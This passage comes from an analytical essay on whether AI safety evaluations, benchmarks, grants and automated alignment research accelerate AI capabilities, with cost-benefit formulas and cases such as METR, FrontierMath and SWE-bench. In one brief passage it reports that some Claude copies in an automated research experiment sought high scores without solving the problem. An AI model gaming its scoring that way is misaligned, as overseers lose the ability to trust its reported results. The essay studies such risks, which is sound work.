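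| Days regained (*c*) | Net present days if *v* = 1 | If *v* = 2 | If *v* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Acceleration does no net harm if *v* is at least 1/*c*. If no time comes back, it does harm however valuable later days are.

Nobody has measured *c*, and Christiano's reasoning suggests that it depends on what the money buys. If companies buy up the existing chips, they have to wait for new factories before they can grow as fast again, so some of the lost time is recovered. But he thought *c* was well below zero for improvements in the supply and quality of chips, which make later growth easier. He also knew of people who argued that momentum makes *c* negative in general. A slowdown after a burst of spending would support his view, but AI spending kept rising after 2023, so there was no slowdown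 to examine.

There is at least evidence about the direction of *v*. Christiano expected research and policy work on AI risk to grow as systems became more capable, and both have grown. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute opened, under an earlier name, three months after he wrote. More people can therefore use an extra day in 2026 than could in 2023, though nobody knows whether that makes the day worth twice as much. By the same reasoning, speeding up AI does more harm in 2026 than it did in 2023, because the lost time is more valuable.

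### What evaluators hold back

ARC Evals was more cautious than Christiano. On 1 August 2023 it described its tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, but left out the transcripts, the details of its agents and any close discussion of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. One commenter feared that companies would compete for the best score on its tests. ARC Evals had reported only how many agents completed each task, which made it harder to compare models.

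METR later became much more open, and by 2026 it was publishing a score for each named model, along with its data and analysis code. But by then companies were restricting what it could reveal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR (2026) disclosed in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report.

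Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep secrets from its rivals, and outsiders can't tell how much that mattered. But it let METR publish its main conclusions about risk. That fits Christiano's view that the overall level of capability is mostly news to outsiders, while the technical details could help a competitor. Readers can't see the evidence for METR's conclusions, though, so they have to take its word for them.

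### METR's time horizon

METR is best known for the 50% time horizon, a measure of AI ability introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it pays skilled professionals to do the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results. Such a curve can take this form:

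P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to do the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. If *k* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long.

The horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. It also averages over very different tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times also lack an established employee's background knowledge, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours'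 work for a new hire.

Judging by models released since 2019, the horizon doubles about every seven months, but Rein said that a four-month doubling time had been a much better guide since 2024. Models then began to exceed what the tasks could measure. METR (2026) noted in January that even its enlarged set contained relatively few tasks the newest models could not do, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

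*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with just over threefold at the seven-month rate. Models did worse at work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

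The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in these times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

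The horizons may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, people who extrapolate from the chart overrate both the danger of current models and their commercial promise. The chart could still attract as much money, because investors respond to the published number.

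### Does the graph set the pace it records?

METR's graph has reached a very wide audience. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites a Google DeepMind engineer who described it as many people's introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal. Christiano had wanted results to reach outsiders like this. But the results also reached investors, and *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026) argues that the graph has probably increased the risk from AI. Its writer, who had built one of METR's tasks, was "less proud" of that work in hindsight.

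The essay's main example is a January 2026 article in which the venture capital firm Sequoia singled out the performance of long-horizon agents as the exponential curve to bet on, citing METR's measurements. The essay compares METR's graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who co-founded a chip company, later called the law a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind unless they kept up with the curve, and invested accordingly. On this view, METR's graph helps cause the growth it records, even if no company trains on METR's tasks. The author thinks AI companies and investors gain more from the graph than the public does, since people can judge AI by using it. But the author concedes that governments also seem to learn from the graph, and is unsure about its overall effect.

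Sequoia's article shows that investors cite the graph, but not that they would have spent less without it. Companies don't appear to have used the article's forecast as a plan either. Sequoia used the seven-month doubling time to predict that agents would reliably do a full day's work by 2028, but in 2026 METR was reporting that they could do a working week's. The two figures may assume different levels of reliability, but a company that aimed only to match Sequoia's forecast would have fallen well behind.

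The faster growth also began before METR published the graph, which limits what the graph can have caused. Rein recalled that a colleague drew the first version in December 2024 from that year's models, which already showed the four-month doubling. METR published its paper in March 2025. The later change from four months to 3.6 is small enough that differences in method could explain it.

The graph could still have sped up AI, however. Rein suggested that the trend may depend on spending that is also growing exponentially, and such growth can continue only while investors believe in it. If the graph was part of why they did, it would have helped sustain a trend that might otherwise have slowed. METR's data can't show whether this happened or the trend would have continued anyway.

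A METR employee, speaking personally, had answered a similar worry in an earlier online discussion. The employee argued that if the graph's main effect were to attract investment in self-improving AI, companies would be asking METR how to make their models better agents, customers would be choosing models by time horizon, and company plans would set targets for it. In the employee's view, companies already believed that AI might soon improve itself and were working towards that, but the public did not believe it, so the graph mostly informed people who needed it. METR had also kept many tasks private, published no leaderboard and avoided colouring the models by company. Someone at an AI company agreed that outsiders exaggerate how much companies care about benchmarks, and said their company worked on long tasks and AI research for reasons unrelated to METR's benchmark.

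Both had an interest in playing down the graph's influence. Their replies answer the charge that companies train towards METR's measure better than the charge that it attracts money. In November 2025 an OpenAI employee wrote, perhaps half-jokingly, that the graph was holding up the world's stock markets.

Even so, the effect on timelines is probably small. Suppose the graph raised AI investment in one year by 1%, which would be billions of dollars. If progress is proportional to spending, as in the estimates for ChatGPT, this would bring powerful AI forward by less than four days. If each month of acceleration adds 0.1 points of risk, the graph would have to reduce risk by just over 0.01 points to compensate. A slightly better law or company policy might achieve that, so the case for the graph depends largely on whether anyone has used it to reduce risk. The essay's example of its use in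 government is only an advocacy group's call for regulation.

### How much evaluators' own agents add

One critic argued that evaluation groups face a dilemma. A group that fails to bring out a model's full capabilities creates unwarranted confidence that the model is safe, but a group that succeeds publicly shows everyone how to make it more capable.

METR (2024) measured how much its own efforts added to GPT-4's performance, using 195 fairly easy tasks. With the same simple agent program, the success rate was 5% for the raw pretrained model and 30% for the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further. METR then tried to improve the agent by rewriting the prompts, adding tools, and training a reward model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant.

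OpenAI's training had therefore added about three times as much to the agent's performance as METR's work, and roughly as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. Anyone who wanted a better agent would have gained more by waiting for OpenAI's next version than by copying METR. METR warned that its results may exaggerate the effect of OpenAI's training, because it had spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model. It also warned that they may understate what others could achieve, because it could not fully retrain GPT-4.

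RLHF and related training barely changed GPT-4's average exam score, but in the experiment, OpenAI's further training greatly improved the model's ability to carry out tasks, which multiple-choice exams do not test.

METR (2026) later compared its agent programs with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's program in 50.7% of samples and Codex did so in 14.5%, so neither was clearly better than METR's. One of METR's two programs was a very simple loop that takes an action, looks at the result and repeats, so a company would find little in it to copy.

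These results weaken the charge that METR makes models more capable, but they don't resolve the other half of the dilemma. The success of reasoning models later showed that further training could still bring large gains, though METR's work on agents had given little sign of this. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, METR's co-founder said outsiders had found fewer ways to improve GPT-4's performance than METR had forecast. But she also said METR had no systematic way to rule out gains from methods nobody had tried.

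Barnes said she would be more reassured if evaluators trained a model on examples of a skill that a dangerous task requires and found that it could not learn the skill. That would be a stronger test than prompting, but whenever the model did learn, the evaluators would have produced a more capable model and a set of training data. Weaker tests such as prompting are less likely to speed up AI, but their reassuring results are less trustworthy.

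### FrontierMath

The research institute Epoch AI, which had received much of its funding from donors concerned about AI risk, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. The benchmark was a collection of new mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved about 25%. Epoch AI did not disclose until then that OpenAI had supported the project.

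After complaints in January 2025, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch AI was holding back. It had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and admitted that it should have pushed harder for openness. Some mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

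A company can benefit from a test without training on it. OpenAI could use the problems and worked solutions to see where a model's reasoning failed and to choose between training methods. This would have been useful in late 2024, when older mathematics tests were quickly becoming too easy for reasoning models. There is no public evidence of how OpenAI used the material. The released version of o3 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The drop from OpenAI's December result does not show that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the released version differed from the one tested in December and probably used less computing power.

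OpenAI was paying for the work and could have hired other mathematicians, so the project probably made little difference to the speed of AI progress. The secrecy did a different kind of harm, because mathematicians worried about faster AI could not refuse to write problems for OpenAI if they didn't know about its role.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench shows how fixing a benchmark for safety reasons can help the whole industry. Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago released it in October 2023. It consists of 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, and a model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, wanted to use it to track how well models could work without supervision. The team found that many tasks were vague or had tests that rejected correct solutions,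 so the benchmark understated what models could do.

In August 2024 OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software developers had checked. GPT-4o's best score was 33%, about double its score on the original set. By Christiano's reasoning, this improved safety, because he regarded underestimating a model as one of the easiest ways for precautions to fail.

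The benchmark also gave every developer a more reliable target. If half the tasks in a test reject correct answers, a model that solves an extra 10% of the workable tasks gains only five points overall, and a developer may overlook the improvement. Two months later, Anthropic advertised a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a score of 49%, up from the previous version's 33%. The benchmark soon became standard in announcements of new models, and by late 2025 the best score was about 81%. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026 because leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, and many of the tasks they still failed had faulty tests.

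Coding was already a valuable product, so companies would have worked on it without this benchmark. How much the benchmark helped them depends on what private tests they already had. Defenders of public benchmarks often say that AI companies have plenty of their own and gain little from another. Barnes, however, said in 2024 that she had not seen much evidence of really good benchmarks inside companies, and that most people find making them tedious. If she was right, a carefully checked public set may have saved developers some time, though outsiders would find it hard to tell how much.

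### From tests to training environments

A test for an agent usually consists of instructions, a computer system to work in and a program that scores the result. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers needs the same three things, so a developer can turn the test into a training environment with few changes.

The SWE-bench format has been used to train models as well as test them. The original benchmark came with about 19,000 training examples from other projects. In December 2024 another group released SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 similar tasks for training agents, and used it to raise an open model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified by up to 19 percentage points. In 2025 some of SWE-bench's creators released a method that generated 50,000 more tasks automatically. Start-ups began selling training environments to AI companies, and The Information reported that Anthropic's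 leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them within a year.

METR's own tasks are less likely to have become training material. METR keeps many of them private, and when it tests open models it uses only hosting companies that keep no data from those tasks. The tasks would also save a large company very little money. Rein guessed that timing people on the main set had cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. He said that creating the tasks was harder and more expensive, but a company with a billion-dollar budget could easily afford to build its own. Programmers were using automatic tests to check code long before SWE-bench, so AI developers would probably have arrived at this kind of training without help from evaluators.

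Tests of judgement may be more likely to speed up AI. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to tasks that nobody can score quickly, such as choosing a new research direction, and METR found models weaker on tasks that need judgement. METR's staff scored the AI-designed evaluations themselves, which is too slow and expensive for training. But evaluators have good reason to want a cheap automatic scorer, because it would let them test many more models. Developers could use the same scorer as a reward where they most lack one. Keeping the tasks secret would give little protection if evaluators published the scorer.

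## How funders and laboratories have weighed the objection

Funders and research managers have to choose projects long before anyone can estimate *r*, *s* or *t* for them. They have mostly relied on written rules and their own judgement, and they have often had a personal or commercial interest in the answer.

### The OpenAI grant of 2017

In March 2017, the foundation Open Philanthropy (2017), since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. This was three months before OpenAI announced its first results with human feedback. OpenAI was then a non-profit that worked mostly on advancing the state of the art in AI.

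The foundation expected to gain more from the partnership than from the research it would fund. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. The foundation wanted to be close to any company or laboratory that was trying to build transformative AI, did leading research and employed top researchers. OpenAI's ability to advance AI counted in favour of the grant because it would make OpenAI influential. The main text of the foundation's case does not mention faster progress as a drawback.

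A defender can still argue that *t* was small, because OpenAI had other large sources of money. According to a reply in the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, OpenAI's co-founder Sam Altman was inviting the foundation to join in, and would not have minded much if it had declined. If so, the grant hardly changed OpenAI's pace. The board seat was harder to replace, since another donor might not have used it to argue for safety.

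What the board seat achieved is unclear. A commenter in the same discussion says that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to establish what difference a board member makes. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. The foundation had planned to review informally each year, and more fully after three years, whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing AI risk. Someone who later looked for a published review could not find one. Critics often call the grant a mistake, but no public accounting lets them or its defenders compare the influence the foundation gained with the help it gave OpenAI.

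Open Philanthropy also had close personal ties to OpenAI's staff. It disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff reviewed the foundation's explanation before publication. The disclosure gives readers reason to put less weight on the foundation's judgement, but it doesn't provide an independent assessment.

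### A vote on agent benchmarks

By 2023 the foundation was treating acceleration as a drawback. Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, wanted to fund benchmarks showing how close language-model agents were to doing important real-world work, including AI research. She expected the benchmarks to shorten timelines but thought the benefits were larger, because good measurements could persuade people that powerful AI was near and could support rules that take effect when models reach a given level of ability.

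Cotra worried about the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Suppose ten funders independently judge a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A funder can guard against this by asking how the others would vote.

She therefore sent a survey to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on AI risk for several years, and 30 replied. Eleven were positive about the plan, 14 leaned positive, 4 had no idea, and 1 leaned negative. Eleven of the 30 had felt torn at first. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, only 18 of the 47 would have been against the plan, so non-response alone can't have hidden a majority against it.

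The choice of respondents could matter more. Cotra tried to include the main schools of thought, but everyone on the list worked professionally on reducing AI risk, and some worked at AI companies or had helped to found the evaluation groups that such a programme would benefit. A survey of people who wanted to stop AI development might have come out differently. Respondents were also told to ignore opportunity cost, so a vote in favour meant only that they thought the programme was better than nothing.

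In his written answer, Nate Soares said he had no idea whether the plan was good. He thought that tests could create a false sense of security and that nobody had a workable plan for responding to bad results. These doubts were more about *s* than *t*. Oliver Habryka leaned positive but said his answer depended on how much research on advanced agents the money paid for. A $5 million training run on many game environments seemed bad to him, but fine-tuning runs costing less than about $1 million were probably good. He was less sure that general interpretability research was worth doing at all.

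In its late 2023 call for proposals for AI agent benchmarks, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI but concluded that "the risks, while real, were outweighed by the benefits". It excluded proposals whose main aim was to design better agents, and gave ReAct, Toolformer and Reflexion, three techniques for making language models use tools or learn from their mistakes, as examples of ineligible work. But applicants had to test at least one agent on their benchmark, and the foundation accepted that some would improve agent design in the process. Staff also told applicants that in some cases they could reduce the risk by not releasing a benchmark. The programme closed in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants.

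The exclusion covered agents but not the benchmarks themselves. The foundation preferred tasks from real professions, with a range of difficulty and partial credit for incomplete work, so that scores would rise gradually and give early warning. These features may also have made the benchmarks good for training, since a developer using reinforcement learning wants much the same things. If a task takes hundreds of actions and is scored only pass or fail, a weak agent almost never earns a reward and learns very little, whereas partial credit rewards the attempts that came closer.

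Cotra also had a conflict of interest because she was married to Christiano, whose organisation had set up ARC Evals, later called METR. She excluded ARC Evals from applying, although the call gave the group's tasks as an example of a suitable project.

### Criteria in other calls for proposals

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and its partner Open Philanthropy opened a $20 million programme to fund research on the safety of machine-learning systems. The programme followed a year of negotiation, according to the announcement *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) ruled out proposals that "increase safety primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. This rule resembles the 2022 proposal that researchers measure safety and capability together,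 but the call did not require applicants to measure their work's effect on capability.

One reader pointed out that the rule excludes little. It bars work that makes a system safer only by making it more competent, but a tool for understanding models could pass even if it were more useful to capabilities researchers than to safety researchers. The rest of the call supports this reading. NSF asked for methods that would work on the most advanced systems, and said that safety might require methods for improving performance by adapting a model's internal logic, which is close to what Goodfire now sells.

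The Center for AI Safety's *$250K in Prizes* required entries in its SafeBench competition to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities". The aim was to encourage progress in safety without also encouraging it in capabilities. Judges chose eight winners from nearly a hundred entries. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* (2025) lists Cybench among the three that won first prize. Cybench consists of forty professional-level hacking challenges, so a higher score means that a model is better at hacking. Of the runners-up, one tested whether agents could exploit real flaws in websites, and another tested whether models could correct errors in biology laboratory procedures.

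These are capability tests by any ordinary definition. They satisfy the rule if "delineate" means stating whether a benchmark measures safety or capabilities, but not if it means that progress on the benchmark must be progress in safety. The judges had good reasons to want them, and government institutes in the US and UK were already using Cybench to assess models. The competition's rules allowed organisers to keep a dangerous dataset private, yet the code and data for all eight winners are public.

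The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on how AI systems and people can cooperate, has the strictest wording. Its *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes work, "regardless of framing", if the main contribution is a system that does a task better and the safety analysis is "secondary or post hoc". Reviewers therefore have to judge for themselves what a project mainly contributes.

In research on cooperative AI, helpful abilities can be difficult to separate from harmful ones. An agent that understands others well can cooperate with them or deceive them, and an agent that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore asks for faster progress on abilities that improve welfare in many settings than on those that are just as useful for manipulation or coercion. This applies differential progress to two kinds of capability, and the foundation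 accepts that some capability will increase.

The Cooperative AI Foundation prefers to fund work that would not happen without its money. Its *Research Grants 2025* (2025) gives commercially valuable research as an example of what the foundation is unlikely to fund, because other investors will usually pay for such work. This preference helps filter out the projects most likely to attract money to AI. The drawback is that the replaceability argument then applies in reverse. If nobody else would have done a project, its side effects, like its benefits, would not have happened without the grant.

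The Cooperative AI Foundation's trustees and advisers include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* describes a $10 million call that appears to be the source of the strict wording. If so, Google DeepMind, which builds frontier models, was a partner in a programme that does not fund work to improve models. The foundation needs people who understand AI systems, and it relies heavily on outside reviewers when its own advisers or contractors apply for grants, but the companies still have an interest in where the line is drawn between research that can be funded and research that can't.

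Other funders' criteria do not mention the side effect. The UK's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025, with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among its backers. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets five tests for initial applications: whether the proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. None of the tests covers capability gains, although each backer may score full applications by its own criteria.

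The British fund and the Cooperative AI Foundation also take nearly opposite views of commercial work. The UK government advertised venture capital "to accelerate commercial alignment solutions", whereas the foundation treats commercial value as a reason to leave a project to others. A product that makes models reliably do what customers want could, like InstructGPT, be both an alignment solution and a reason to buy more AI. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* is now closed to applications, and the institute does not expect to run a similar programme in 2026.

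Funders can also limit the side effect by choosing what work to request. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research with a budget of about $40 million, includes an area called externalising reasoning. Here Open Philanthropy asks for ways to train a model that is very weak when it must answer at once but much stronger when it writes out its reasoning, which would keep the capability gain in text that people can read. In another area, it asks for more transparent designs and says that they don't have to compete with the best existing models. An applicant can meet both requests without improving any frontier model, though a successful method for the first could still help other developers.

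Funders seldom publish refusals, so it is not known how often these criteria have stopped a project. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker for which Habryka had assessed applications, has published reasons mostly for the grants it made. A rule may also deter people from applying if they expect a refusal. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a rule has kept out many harmful projects or has never changed a decision.

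### Research organisations that restrict themselves

A research organisation can make these decisions later than a funder, once it has results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, took the most restrictive approach. In November 2018 Soares, then its director, announced that most of its new research would stay private unless the institute chose to release a particular result, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. The institute was looking for clearer ways to think about intelligent systems, and he thought such insights could also help people build them.

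Soares had reasons besides the risk of publication. He wanted researchers to follow ideas wherever they led, and thought they would avoid some lines of thought if they expected to publish everything. He also wanted them to spend their time solving problems instead of explaining partial results to outsiders.

The secrecy also caused problems inside the institute. Jessica Taylor, who worked there until 2017, recalled that managers had told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because a colleague might have to reveal that a project was secret. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the main research effort had largely failed, and that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to prioritize it. Outsiders could not learn much from the failure because they had seen little of the work. The institute later moved most of its effort to advocacy and policy.

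The institute had to decide whether to publish before it knew whether its ideas would work, so their failure doesn't show that secrecy was the wrong choice. Publishing the failed ideas would probably have done little to speed up AI and might have let others find the mistakes sooner, but if the ideas had worked, secrecy could have prevented a large acceleration.

Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022, tried to keep this kind of control while allowing more to circulate. Under its published policy, only named individuals could know about secret projects, only defined groups could know about private ones, and anyone could know about public ones. The policy was mainly meant to restrict ideas that could speed up the arrival of AGI. Connor Leahy, the chief executive, coordinated the system and had access to every restricted project. The system resembled the graded publication that Marius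 Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan later proposed, but it operated within one firm. Conjecture had investors and hoped to sell products, so Leahy also had commercial reasons for secrecy.

Anthropic accepted much more of the risk. In its March 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company argued that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need access to such models and Anthropic should build them. It considered faster capability progress a drawback and said this was why it generally did not publish its capabilities research. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, and began offering Claude to customers only after the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed.

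Christiano praised Anthropic's restraint at the time. The company had a chatbot very like ChatGPT well before OpenAI released its own, but gave it almost no publicity, despite believing that showing it off would help to raise money. Christiano thought critics should object when companies deliberately create excitement about AI, not when safety research makes a product more useful. But he was not persuaded that safety researchers should build larger models sooner to study them. He thought they should do what they could with existing models and start the rest when better ones became available. He argued that researchers tend to overvalue being first, because much of what they would find early is easy to find later.

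Anthropic's restraint over releases had ended by March 2024, when it advertised Claude 3 Opus as better than its rivals on most common benchmarks. By the reasoning of its 2023 statement, releasing a model does less harm when the public already has something similar, but this reasoning didn't cover a model that led the field. Anthropic can still make its other argument, that a safety-minded company at the frontier can do research and influence rivals in ways that a follower can't. However, the company that judges whether this benefit justifies a release also earns the revenue from it. Anthropic's rule against publishing capability advances has lasted longer. The redactions it required in METR's 2026 assessment had the same stated aim of not helping other developers.

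*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm. Shah and colleagues think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favour safety measures that developers can quickly add to existing training methods. Companies can also easily use such measures in their products. The plan lists "improving AI capabilities", alongside testing and gradual release, as a way to prevent harm from honest mistakes by AI systems. This is reasonable for that kind of harm, but Hendrycks and Mazeika would count the same research as a capability gain.

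Google DeepMind also restricts publication separately from this plan. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI and that researchers often had to persuade several members of staff before publishing. According to the report, the restrictions were meant to protect Google's competitive position. They can slow the spread of capability advances, as a safety rule would. But they don't stop the company from publishing a risky result when it expects to gain from doing so, and they may hold back safety findings that would help rivals.

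### Automating alignment research

The hardest current case is the attempt to build AI systems that do alignment research themselves. Such a system has to read papers, propose ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results, and a system that can do all this can also do most of it for capabilities research.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, had argued the year before that evaluating research is easier than producing it. If that is true, a few experts can supervise a large amount of research done by AI. The alternative was to rely on a few hundred people to keep up with a much larger industry.

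The team developed an experiment that later tests of automated research have also used. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model labels examples and a stronger model learns from the labels, much as people might one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers measure how much of the stronger model's ability survives the poor supervision:

share of gap recovered = (trained − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

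Here *weak* is the weaker model's score, *trained* is the stronger model's score after learning from the weaker one, and *ceiling* is the stronger model's score after learning from correct answers. If these are 60%, 75% and 80%, the method has recovered three-quarters of the gap between *weak* and *ceiling*.

In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this problem with little human direction. The copies recovered 97% of the gap, compared with the 23% that two human researchers had recovered in a week by refining existing methods. However, Anthropic found no significant improvement when it tried the best method on one of its own larger models. Some copies also looked for ways to score well without solving the problem.

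The experiment supports Anthropic's main argument for this research, that computing power can make up for a shortage of safety researchers. It also shows that the side effect is hard to separate from the benefit, because a method that recovers the whole gap gets better performance from a strong model without good labels. This would help both people supervising systems they can't fully check and any company training a model where correct answers are expensive to obtain.

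A second justification is that AI systems will soon speed up AI research whatever safety teams do. Shah and colleagues consider a runaway loop plausible, in which automated research leads to more and better AI systems, which then automate more research. People would have very little time to notice new problems, so AI systems may have to take on more of the safety work. They say their approach could be adapted to building an AI safety researcher, though that is not its main aim. On this argument, *t* is small because companies are already automating capabilities research, and *s* is large because human safety researchers would otherwise fall behind.

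Critics reply that alignment research may benefit less from automation than capabilities research does. A developer can check a new training method by running it and looking at the score, but nobody can check that way whether a method will keep a far more capable system honest. Yudkowsky has long objected that people would have to trust an AI system before they could rely on its research on making AI trustworthy. A system might also produce convincing but wrong research without intending to deceive anyone.

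A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that at today's pace alignment researchers need *A* years to finish the work that a dangerous system would require, and capabilities researchers need *C* years to build that system. If automation multiplies their speeds by *a* and *k*, the time to spare is:

margin = *C* / *k* − *A* / *a*

The table uses invented values of four years for *A* and five years for *C*.

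| Alignment speed (*a*) | Capabilities speed (*k*) | Alignment finished after | Dangerous system after | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 years | 5 years | 12 months |
| 4 | 4 | 1 year | 1 year 3 months | 3 months |
| 4 | 2 | 1 year | 2 years 6 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 4 | 2 years | 1 year 3 months | −9 months |

If both kinds of research speed up equally, alignment research still finishes first, but companies and governments have three months instead of a year to act on the results. If capabilities research speeds up twice as much, the system arrives before the alignment research is done. Automation therefore helps most if it speeds up alignment research considerably more than capabilities research.

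There is little evidence on whether safety or capabilities research will speed up more. Models designed poor evaluations for METR, which suggests that safety work requiring judgement will be among the last to speed up. But capabilities research often needs very large training runs, and cheaper researchers do not increase the supply of chips. Some alignment research uses small models or none, so it may be less limited by that supply.

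A company can also choose how to use its automated researchers, so the outcome depends partly on whether it keeps its promises. In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. One commenter noted that this was less than it sounded, because the computing power used for training had been growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate, a fifth of its 2023 computing power would be less than 0.1% of its total four years later. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team had never received even the promised share. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Leike moved to Anthropic.

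OpenAI's public goal then became more general. The 2023 plan was for a system that would do alignment research. In October 2025 Altman said that the company aimed to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a researcher could still work on alignment, but OpenAI would have to keep choosing to use it that way while competing with rivals who used theirs to build better models.

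Some safety donors want automated research tools to be available to everyone. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025) makes automated research one of four areas in a programme that spends about $5 million a year on reducing AI risk. The institute later asked for open-source research agents that can generate hypotheses, design experiments and be "adapted across domains". Publishing these agents lets safety groups without a large company's resources use them, but nobody can then reserve them for safety, and agents that work across domains will also work for capabilities research. The programme's budget is tiny by industry standards, so its effect on timelines is probably small unless it produces something the AI companies lack.

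A company could instead limit the speed of its own progress. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that each company work out how fast it can safely advance and commit not to go faster. This limits *k* in the formula above but lets *a* rise. The proposal makes an exception if the commitment would let a demonstrably less cautious competitor get ahead. Companies tend to regard themselves as more careful than their rivals, so they might all claim the exception. It would work much better if someone outside the companies decided when it applied.

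### Safety research under a pause

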